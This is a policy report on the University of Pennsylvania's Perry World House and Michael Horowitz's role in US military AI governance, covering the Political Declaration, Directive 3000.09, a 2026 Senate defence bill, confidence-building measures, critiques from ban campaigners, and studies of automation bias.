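# Perry World House and military AI governance: its influence and record

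## What is Perry World House, and how does it compare with other centres working on military AI?

Perry World House is the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global policy research and engagement. It opened in September 2016 on the university's Philadelphia campus and works on climate change, democracy, human rights and security. Its security programme includes the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military technologies spread between countries, leads the AI work and directs the centre. He was away from 2022 to 2024, running an office for emerging technology policy at the US Defense Department.

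### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area, compares its sensor data with a stored description of a target, and dives on a match without a person's approval. A drone that a pilot steers and fires by remote control does not qualify.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or courses of action, and an officer makes the final decision. How much judgment the officer can exercise depends on the time and information available, so in practice such a system can differ little from one that acts without human approval.

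Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce the risk of accident or misreading without prohibiting a weapon. In a panel discussion published as CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Horowitz's examples included greater transparency, shared standards, and an agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the Cold War accord that set rules for American and Soviet ships meeting at sea. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research included publishing a weapons policy, since it lets other states see what rules a military has set itself. The panel also favoured a public American commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

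### A small part of a broad centre

Penn invested $17.8 million in Perry World House, according to the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, in *Perry World House opens with former UN High Commissioner* (2016). The centre is named after Richard Perry, an alumnus and trustee who was its main donor. It aims to bring academics and policymakers together. Teaching is also a large part of its work, with about 30 undergraduates joining as student fellows each year. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House set to commemorate 10th anniversary this fall* (2026), Horowitz said the centre's "comparative advantage" was the students and faculty who take part in its work. The newspaper also reported that the centre would mark the anniversary by checking how accurate its past reports and predictions had been.

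Perry World House's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) gives the fullest description of the centre's size. It lists 15 staff, six postdoctoral fellows and about twenty visiting fellows. A 17-member faculty council gives strategic guidance. In summer 2024 the centre replaced its two original research themes, "Global Order" and "Global Shifts", with four programmes: security, climate, global justice and human rights, and democracy. Each has faculty leaders and one dedicated programme manager. The report names donors but gives no budget total. The only technology funding for which it gives a figure is a $250,000 gift from Ted Schlein, a Penn alumnus, for work on emerging technologies.

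Military AI takes up a modest share of this work. One of the twelve key security events in the annual report has AI in its title. It was a workshop on AI governance that the centre ran jointly with Penn's business, engineering and law schools. Another, a side event at the Munich Security Conference, dealt with the "age of precise mass", Horowitz's subject of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers, and touched on AI and autonomy. The rest concerned Iran, Syria, maritime security, the Indo-Pacific and similar subjects. In October 2026, the website menu on the event page Perry World House's *Israel at a Crossroads* (2026) listed twelve projects, two of which had technology in their names. Judging by its events, the centre looks like a general foreign-policy institute, though event lists understate research because articles come out in journals under their authors' names.

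### Horowitz's career

Horowitz joined the Penn faculty in 2007. In his first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argued that which countries adopt an innovation depends largely on the money and organisational change it requires. He asks a similar question in his later work on AI. The posts below come mainly from his curriculum vitae.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Fellow in the Pentagon's policy office, on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship |
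| 2014–2021 | Adjunct senior fellow, Center for a New American Security (CNAS) |
| 2014–2017, 2018–2022 | Consultant to the Pentagon's policy office |
| 2015–2019 | Associate director, Perry World House |
| 2019–2020 | Interim director, Perry World House |
| 2019–2021 | Consultant to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress set up |
| 2020–2022 | Director, Perry World House |
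| 2021–2022 | Senior fellow, Council on Foreign Relations |
| April 2022–August 2024 | Deputy assistant secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of its new policy office for emerging technology |
| From August 2024 | Faculty director, Perry World House |

While Horowitz was at the Pentagon, the philosopher Michael Weisberg ran the centre as interim director. Marie Harf, a former State Department adviser, joined as executive director in February 2024 and took charge of programming and administration. Horowitz returned on 14 August 2024.

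Horowitz therefore did the government work he is best known for when he was not running the centre. Krueger's (2025) profile in Penn's alumni magazine credits him with writing, as a Pentagon official, the Political Declaration, the non-binding statement on military AI that the United States launched in February 2023. Colin Kahl, who hired him, told Krueger that Horowitz had also helped draft one of the department's first directives on autonomous weapons during the 2013 fellowship. The dates do not quite fit, since the department first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012.

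### The Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project

Most of the centre's research on military AI belongs to a single project under Horowitz's direction. The project's web page, Perry World House's *Emerging Technologies and Global Politics Project*, sets out four lines of research:

- what makes the public and national security elites willing to adopt new technologies;
- how those technologies will affect deterrence and strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis;
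- whether confidence-building measures can lower the risk of accidental or inadvertent conflict;
- how general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses across the whole economy, affect economic and military power.

The listed outputs cover a mix of topics. They include an article in the journal *Orbis* on confidence-building measures for military AI and another in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on who takes the blame when an AI-controlled system causes an accident. They also include two reports on how the US government could forecast world events by pooling many people's probability estimates, and a paper on norms for cyberspace.

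The project's most systematic research was a survey of AI researchers, which the centre ran with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then home to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The survey covered where leading researchers might move and why, which matters to governments that want to attract them. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The team contacted 3,030 researchers who had papers accepted, mostly in 2018, at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed the survey. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, which limits the scope for picking out convenient results afterwards.

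Respondents saw a list of ten countries, minus the one they lived in, and marked those they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among respondents living outside the United States, 58% marked it. Britain followed with 35%, then Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). Few researchers marked China overall, but 53% of those who had taken their first degree there did.

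When asked what would matter in such a move, 91% of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79% lifestyle and culture, 66% the political climate, 60% personal relations, and 47% ease of immigration or incentives in the destination country. In response to a separate question, 69% of researchers living in the United States said that visa and immigration problems seriously hindered good AI research there, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada. In Switzerland, China, Germany and France, the figure was between 10% and 18%.

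These are intentions stated at one moment, before the pandemic, and some of the national groups are tiny, with 21 respondents living in China and 22 in each of Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The American figure is more reliable because it draws on 209 residents. Zwetsloot and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of foreign AI doctoral graduates of American universities, in which 60% reported significant trouble with the US immigration system. Their own survey barely deals with weapons. It belongs to the project's fourth line, on the sources of national power, and is representative of the centre's more academic work.

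### CNAS, CSET and GovAI

The centre also typically holds expert meetings and publishes reports on them. In September 2019, it brought academics, officials, diplomats and industry representatives to Philadelphia for a colloquium with four closed panels, one of them on AI and international security. A day of public talks followed, with John Kerry and the former defence secretary Ash Carter among the speakers. *How Emerging Technologies Are Rewiring the Global Order*, the resulting report, includes a poll of 22 participants. Its three recommendations are to make emerging technologies interoperable, encourage work across disciplines, and invest in digital public goods. The poll shows only what a small group of invited guests thought, and the recommendations are so general that they give an official little to act on. Such meetings are probably more valuable for the contacts that participants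 make.

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, writes more directly for government officials. It focuses on American national security and has a programme on technology and an initiative on AI and global security. It mostly publishes policy reports and short guides. In 2015, for instance, it published a primer on autonomous weapons by Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Kelley Sayler for delegates to the UN talks. It reaches government through such publications and through its fellows' advisory work.

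The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is the closest to Perry World House in structure, because it too belongs to a university, Georgetown in Washington. Only one of Perry World House's many projects is on technology, whereas CSET has worked solely on security and emerging technology since it was founded in 2019. CSET is also larger. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as having become the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy. That is CSET's own estimate, but the report does describe seven teams, one of which studies the adoption of AI for national security. The top category in its donor list is for gifts of a million dollars or more, at least four times the Schlein gift.

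CSET's research relies heavily on data. In 2025 one team reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese defence contract awards to identify the companies supplying the People's Liberation Army. CSET also reaches government more directly. Two of its researchers testified before congressional committees that year, others briefed congressional staff and security agencies, and CSET reports that its work informed the Pentagon's AI policies. Perry World House relies more on bringing officials to Philadelphia. Its visiting fellows in 2024–25 included Radha Plumb, the Pentagon's former chief digital and AI officer, and Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense.

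GovAI is the furthest of these centres from the defence world. It studies the governance of AI in general, and its contribution to the survey of researchers is typical of its academic side. The survey paper went to a conference on AI, ethics and society, and is addressed to governments in general, as competitors for talent, rather than to a particular ministry.

### Shared people and shared credit

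The four centres are formally separate, but some people have worked with more than one of them. Horowitz was director of CNAS's Ethical Autonomy project, according to an old author note at Defense One, a defence news site, and was also research director of a CNAS task force on AI. Scharre, his regular co-author there, spoke at the 2019 colloquium in Philadelphia. Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, was a visiting fellow at Perry World House in 2024–25. The survey of AI researchers had authors from Perry World House, CSET and GovAI, including GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe. Helen Toner, now CSET's interim executive director, commented on the survey, according to its acknowledgements.

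Lauren Kahn has worked at several of these places. Kahn was an undergraduate research assistant to Horowitz at Penn, then worked at Perry World House, and wrote a series of articles with him. By 2025 Kahn was a senior research analyst at CSET, on assignment to the Pentagon office that Horowitz had led. Kahn told Krueger about meeting the foreign-policy adviser Derek Chollet, then a visiting fellow at Perry World House, and becoming his research assistant. Chollet later became chief of staff to the defence secretary, and Kahn used to drop in on him at the Pentagon. Connections like this may matter more than many reports, though they don't appear in publication lists.

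All this makes credit hard to divide, as with the proposal for confidence-building measures on military AI. Horowitz published it in *Orbis* in 2020 with Kahn and Casey Mahoney, as work of the Perry World House project. In January 2021 he published a version with Scharre as a CNAS report, and later that year another with Kahn in *The Washington Quarterly*. Over the same period he and Scharre were consultants to the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended measures of this kind in March 2021. On the CNAS panel that week, Horowitz welcomed the commission's use of ideas from the CNAS report, and Scharre disclosed that both of them had advised the commission. Perry World House, CNAS and Horowitz as a private adviser could each claim credit for the commission's recommendation.

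Much of the testimony about influence also comes from insiders. Baker, who praises Horowitz's Pentagon record in Krueger's profile, was his direct superior there and held her fellowship at his centre in the academic year the profile appeared. Her account may well be accurate, but it is not independent. Dates help somewhat in deciding which institution to credit for Horowitz's work. What he did in office between April 2022 and August 2024 was the government's work, whatever he had written beforehand. Dates help much less for 2015 to 2021, when he held posts at both Perry World House and CNAS.

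## How much of its work reached government policy and later research?

The strongest claim for Perry World House's influence concerns the Political Declaration, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Horowitz told Krueger that the document drew partly on an article he had written at the centre with a former student.

Other researchers have cited Horowitz's work on confidence-building measures. The US government adopted some of the same ideas, though it had other sources for most of them. There is no good evidence yet that any military uses AI differently as a result.

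### What states promise in the declaration

The United States launched the declaration in The Hague in February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of conferences for governments, companies and researchers. The declaration covers every military use of AI, including logistics, intelligence and weapons. The first version had 12 principles and the revised version that November had ten, according to Kahn (2024), *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*.

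Most of the ten measures concern how a state manages its own forces, including legal reviews, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Endorsing states also agree to make their commitment public, release what each considers "appropriate information" about how it carries out the commitment, and keep discussing the subject with one another. The full text, available in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), provides for no inspections, deadlines or penalties.

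### Did the text come from Penn?

Krueger does not name the article that Horowitz had in mind. Two 2021 articles by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who graduated from Penn in 2019, fit the description. "How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 12 January, argued that the new administration could promote cooperation on military AI, and so reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict, while still pursuing American military leadership. "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures" came out in *The Washington Quarterly* that October.

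The *Bulletin* article fits Horowitz's description well, since both authors gave Perry World House as their affiliation. Horowitz and Kahn also disclosed funding from the Air Force's research office and the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon programme for social science, so the Defense Department had helped pay for research that may later have shaped its own policy. The *Orbis* article fits less well because it had a third author. In it, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that confidence-building measures could help manage the risks of military AI, but only if states adapted the Cold War versions to current conditions.

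The ideas from the CNAS panel in March 2021, such as an incidents agreement for autonomous systems and a pledge on nuclear weapons, suggest what Horowitz wanted at the time. The references in the *Bulletin* article suggest similar interests. They include the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the OECD's AI principles, and a news report headed "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control".

Another obvious source for the declaration is the set of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. The principles, drafted by a panel of outside advisers called the Defense Innovation Board, say that the Pentagon's AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The table compares the declaration's ten measures with the idea of confidence-building and with existing Pentagon policy.

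| Measure in the declaration | Connection with confidence-building | Closest earlier Pentagon policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt principles for responsible AI | Strong: a shared standard for many states | The five ethical principles as a whole |
| Review legality and consider using AI to protect civilians | Weak: mainly about the law of war | Directive 3000.09, on legal review |
| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Weak: internal oversight | Directive 3000.09, on senior review |
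| Minimise unintended bias | Weak | "Equitable" |
| Exercise appropriate care | Weak | "Responsible" |
| Make methods and data open to audit | Partial: open to a state's own staff, not to rivals | "Traceable" |
| Train users and guard against undue trust in machines | Partial: fewer accidents through misuse | "Traceable", and the directive's training rules |
| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Partial: more predictable behaviour | "Reliable" and "governable" |
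| Test systems throughout their life | Strong: fewer accidents through malfunction | "Reliable" |
| Build in safeguards, such as deactivation | Strong: limits the damage from a failure | "Governable" |

The declaration also resembles the ethical principles in its wording. Both call for steps to minimise "unintended bias", for "explicit, well-defined uses", and for the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) also described the declaration as building on the ethical principles, the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI and Directive 3000.09. Most of the content was therefore already American policy, and whoever drafted the declaration could have used it even if Horowitz and Kahn had never written their articles.

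The articles may have contributed more to the declaration's form. The declaration invites other countries to adopt rules that one country had set for itself, to publish information and to meet regularly. This is a typical confidence-building measure, and Kahn describes the declaration as one. The promises about publicity and further talks are also closer to the 2021 proposals than most of the ten measures are.

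Horowitz's more specific ideas had less influence on the declaration. It contains no agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. The February 2023 version included a provision on nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised version dropped it. That provision may have come instead from the US Nuclear Posture Review, which, as Kahn notes, already contained the principle of human control.

There is also no outside confirmation of who wrote the text. CNAS attributed the declaration to the State Department, which announced it. Kahn's article on the declaration doesn't mention Horowitz's role or trace the text to their earlier work together, although it would have been an obvious place to do so. Horowitz ran the relevant policy office at the time, so he quite plausibly played a leading part in the drafting. But the evidence that the declaration began at Penn is his own account in Penn's alumni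 magazine.

### Endorsements, and the American retreat in 2026

Support for the declaration grew quickly at first. It had 31 endorsers when Vice President Kamala Harris spoke about it in November 2023 and 49 by January 2024. The figure of 58, which Krueger took from the State Department's website, dates from 27 November 2024. Those endorsers included Britain, Germany, Israel and Ukraine, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

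Those absences matter more than they would for an ordinary statement of good practice. States developed confidence-building measures in the Cold War to reduce the danger of misunderstanding between adversaries, and none of America's main adversaries has endorsed the declaration. Kahn responds that AI is spreading to many militaries, so it is useful to have countries as different as Singapore and Malawi on the list. That is a reasonable case for the declaration as a way to spread good practice, but those countries' endorsements do little to reduce the risk of an accidental war between the United States and China.

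In April 2023 CNAS warned that without significant American effort the declaration "could easily die on the vine". The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is now unclear, because the administration has neither publicly withdrawn from it nor reaffirmed it. The best indirect evidence comes from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Before it opened, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported that the United States would not "pro-actively drive" the discussions, though it had done so at earlier summits.

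The United States and China then declined to endorse the summit's statement, though about a third of the countries present agreed to it, Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsers later that month, compared with more than 60 for the 2024 summit's document and more than 50 for the first summit's. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, still without the United States.

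Refusing the summit statement does not cancel the Political Declaration, which is a separate document. But the declaration depends on its sponsor to organise meetings and recruit more states, and that sponsor has stepped back from the forum where it launched the declaration.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is more likely to have affected military practice, because it binds the Pentagon's own staff. It requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon system before formal development and again before it enters service, unless the system falls into an exempt category. The department's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in the first review. The head of acquisition replaces the head of research for the second.

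Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the weapon has passed realistic tests, whether operators can understand and control it, and whether its use would be lawful. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander might meet the standard by choosing the area, time and type of target, then letting the weapon find individual targets. This flexibility makes the rule usable for very different systems but makes a breach hard to identify. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous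 Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and campaigners for a ban consider it far too permissive.

Perry World House had no part in the first version of the directive, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, almost four years before the centre opened. Paul Scharre, later Horowitz's co-author at CNAS, led the working group that drafted it. Horowitz's Pentagon fellowship came in 2013, after the directive was issued. The drafting work that Colin Kahl remembers from the fellowship may have concerned how to apply the directive, or Kahl may have misremembered the year.

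Horowitz's connection with the 2023 version is much firmer. The department issued it in January 2023, nine months after he took charge of emerging technology policy and about three weeks before the launch of the Political Declaration. Kahl told Krueger that Horowitz had created a blueprint for using autonomous weapons and AI, and described it as "essentially an instruction to the entire Department of Defense". Kahl hired Horowitz, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but the dates and Horowitz's position are consistent with his account.

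The revision was fairly modest. It kept the two-stage review and the human-judgment standard, added a working group to support the reviewers, and incorporated the 2020 ethical principles. Horowitz therefore helped, as a government official, to update and preserve a policy that others had designed. The centre can fairly claim that it employed an expert the Pentagon wanted, but not that it changed the directive.

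### The Senate defence bill

Congress may turn part of the directive into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and add detail to the human-judgment standard. A statute would prevent defence secretaries from rewriting the directive without asking Congress, as they can now.

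The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its independent testing office would check that weapons worked in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

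The committee also wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the bill is not a move towards prohibition. However, it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which would put into American law a commitment similar to the one dropped from the Political Declaration. The bill would still allow AI to help with nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sought to ban.

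Most of the language came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the draft. Another part came from Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision was meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). These accounts don't link the provisions to Perry World House. Horowitz's influence here is indirect, through the review process his office helped maintain.

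The provisions are not yet law. Democrats blocked the Senate bill in July because they opposed the war in Iran. A week later the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft because the full Senate had not yet passed a text. A week after that, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong AI provisions. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, cited the policy bill by its Senate number, S. 4784, rather than as an enacted law. The two chambers would have to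 agree on a common text before the provisions could take effect.

### Uptake in research

The clearest example of academic influence comes from a field Horowitz and Kahn had not been writing about. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss confidence-building measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the results. The measures it lists include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and risks), labels showing the origin of content, joint exercises, and shared datasets and evaluations.

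Shoker and colleagues took several basic points from the Penn work. They used the *Washington Quarterly* article's distinction between three dangers: accidents, in which a system malfunctions; inadvertent escalation, in which people use a system in a way that intensifies a crisis; and unintentional conflict, which can result when uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it hard for a state to signal its intentions. They also cited that article for the idea that informal measures can start small and develop into formal rules, and the *Orbis* article for the point that states can easily modify or discard informal measures.

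This is good evidence of uptake, since none of the listed authors belonged to Penn and the group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It is weaker evidence of adoption, because some of the proposed measures already existed. OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, five months before the paper appeared, so a company that publishes such cards today is not necessarily following Horowitz and Kahn.

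Citations can also reflect a small circle of authors. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), writing on arms control for AI, cited CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre had written with Horowitz. CNAS published that report on the same day as the *Bulletin* article, and both dealt with confidence-building measures. A reader who came to the idea through CNAS might not associate it with Perry World House. No dated citation counts could be found for the *Bulletin*, *Orbis* or *Washington Quarterly* articles, so their citations cannot be compared with those of other work in the field.

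The UN's interest in confidence-building measures for AI is harder to attribute to Penn's articles. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Ioana Puscas's 2024 study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, drew on a long history of such measures, from the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow to later agreements on cyberspace and outer space. Confidence-building measures were also on the timetable for the 2023 and 2024 talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. With so many precedents, UN officials did not need Penn's articles to think of applying the idea to AI.

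Puscas also found that many governments had called for confidence-building measures but had not held advanced multilateral discussions about what the measures should contain or who should take part. Governments disagreed about the purpose of the measures too. Some insisted that voluntary measures must not replace a binding treaty, while others saw them as a goal in their own right.

Horowitz remains involved in these debates as a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Netherlands launched in connection with the first REAIM summit. The appointment reflects his standing among specialists and gives him another way to reach governments. Like his Pentagon post, it is a personal role, and the commission's recommendations are the work of many people.

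Showing an effect on military practice would require different evidence, such as an endorsing state publishing new testing rules and citing the declaration as the reason, or canceling a system that failed a review the state would not otherwise have held. In early 2024 Kahn was still calling for a way to measure progress on the declaration's principles. The United States may have had little to change, because its own policies supplied most of the text. Any effect would be easier to find among endorsers that had no such policies before 2023.

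## What do campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons object to?

Campaigners for a ban believe that machines should not decide to kill people, and that only a treaty can prevent this. They object to American policy because it permits autonomous weapons under rules they consider too weak and vague. The best-known groups are Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition.

These groups mostly criticise governments. Neither the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) nor the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) mentions Perry World House or Horowitz. The comments from Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) do not mention them either. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at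 the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did criticise Horowitz by name in 2016, but her criticism was about a survey and did not mention the centre.

### Should a machine decide to kill?

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, calls on its website for new international law "to ensure human control over force". It also warns of "digital dehumanisation", its term for the way technology can reduce human value. A weapon that uses sensor data to pick out people treats them as objects to classify. On this view, greater accuracy does not remove the objection, because it is wrong to leave the decision to a machine.

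Horowitz answers mainly by pointing to results. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said the ethical arguments were "not that persuasive" if a weapon hit its target more reliably than an exhausted 18-year-old and a human remained accountable. That is a reasonable reply to fears about mistakes, but it does little to answer people who object to the machine choosing at all, because their objection does not depend on how accurate it is.

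He also points out that autonomy in weapons is decades old. About 40 militaries have used weapons with autonomous functions since the early 1980s. When too many missiles are approaching a ship, for example, an operator can let an algorithm run the Phalanx gun, which then finds and shoots at them itself. A pilot can fire a missile that switches on its own sensor in flight and destroys the radar it detects, even if that radar is on the roof of a school. Some Ukrainian drones can now finish the last kilometre of an attack alone if jamming cuts the pilot's link.

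What a ban would cover depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. Horowitz criticised the AI company Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", saying that "nobody knows what they mean". Human Rights Watch has also used the phrase. A loosely worded ban could cover weapons that have been in service for forty years and are more accurate than the bombs they replaced.

Negotiators could deal with much of this difficulty. A treaty could exempt the Phalanx because it shoots at missiles, and campaigners object above all to weapons that target people. The radar-seeking missile is harder to write rules for because it can kill whoever is near the radar, but such cases are not a reason to reject a treaty.

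### The 2016 survey and the public conscience

Human Rights Watch has also made a legal argument from public opinion. Its report *Losing Humanity* cited the Martens clause, a provision of the Hague Convention of 1899 that refers to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. If most people find killing by machine abhorrent, that would count against its legality.

In a 2013 survey, Carpenter found that a majority of Americans opposed fully autonomous weapons. Military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed (Carpenter 2013, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*).

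In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) asked whether that opposition would hold in particular circumstances. One group of Americans answered a question similar to Carpenter's, with no added context. According to Carpenter, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Other groups first read a scenario, for instance that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to argue that public opposition put the weapons in conflict with the Martens clause.

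Carpenter's main objection, in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, was that the scenarios described only the weapons' advantages. No group read about malfunctions, civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war, although respondents in her own survey had raised these fears unprompted. She also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, so an experiment that invites them to set morality aside for practical gain cannot measure it. In her survey, most supporters had wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles. She added that half of Horowitz's respondents stayed opposed even after reading favourable scenarios, though that is hard to reconcile with only 48% opposition in the group that read none.

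This exchange has the clearest link to the centre because Horowitz signed his reply as associate director of Perry World House. In Horowitz (2016), *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, he said he had tested whether context changes attitudes and had not claimed to measure the public conscience. He chose favourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and if even those scenarios had failed to move opinion, the opposition would have looked very strong. He also noted that some respondents read that the weapons were no more effective than others, and that his paper took no position on a ban. Carpenter answered in the comments that Horowitz had asked people "to turn their consciences off" long enough to complete the survey.

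The experiment shows that opposition can soften when someone makes a good military case. It gives little indication of where opinion would settle after a full debate, because it tested persuasion in only one direction, and Horowitz expected that unfavourable scenarios would increase opposition. It also used an American convenience sample, so its results are weak evidence about the conscience of humanity for either side. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), an article in *Security Studies*, reported further experiments on how far attitudes to these weapons can shift.

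### Voluntary rules and existing law

On the day the Political Declaration was launched, the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, called it a positive signal but an inadequate response. Michael Klare, a senior fellow there, said that because the principles were not formal rules, a state could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". The association urged the United States to support negotiations on autonomous weapons in the CCW.

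Horowitz replies that binding law already exists. He told Schneider that the laws of war apply to any weapon, from a bow and arrow to an autonomous system. Those laws require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. He also thinks militaries have a strong practical reason to avoid unreliable weapons, since their own soldiers' lives depend on the weapons working.

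Schneider asked what those obligations were worth if a defence secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general was left to object. Horowitz said the problem would then be whether the Pentagon obeys the law, which would be a reason not to do business with it at all rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. He has a point, because a government that ignored existing law might ignore a new treaty too. But a treaty could specify how much autonomy is acceptable and what a human must control, which the general rules don't, and that would make violations easier to identify.

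### Is human judgment a reliable safeguard?

Campaigners make a similar complaint about "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon itself decides which level is appropriate, so outsiders have little basis for holding it to account.

Horowitz says the directive was never meant to keep humans responsible in battle, because separate rules on the use of force do that. The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Either way, much depends on how well people make decisions when a computer is advising them.

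In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether each recommendation was correct.

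People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn think this suggests that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

The result is suggestive, but the participants were civilians, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. They got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so following advice was often sensible.

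A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), dealt with both problems. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the analysis separated good advice from bad, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

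| Result in the easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, whereas the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

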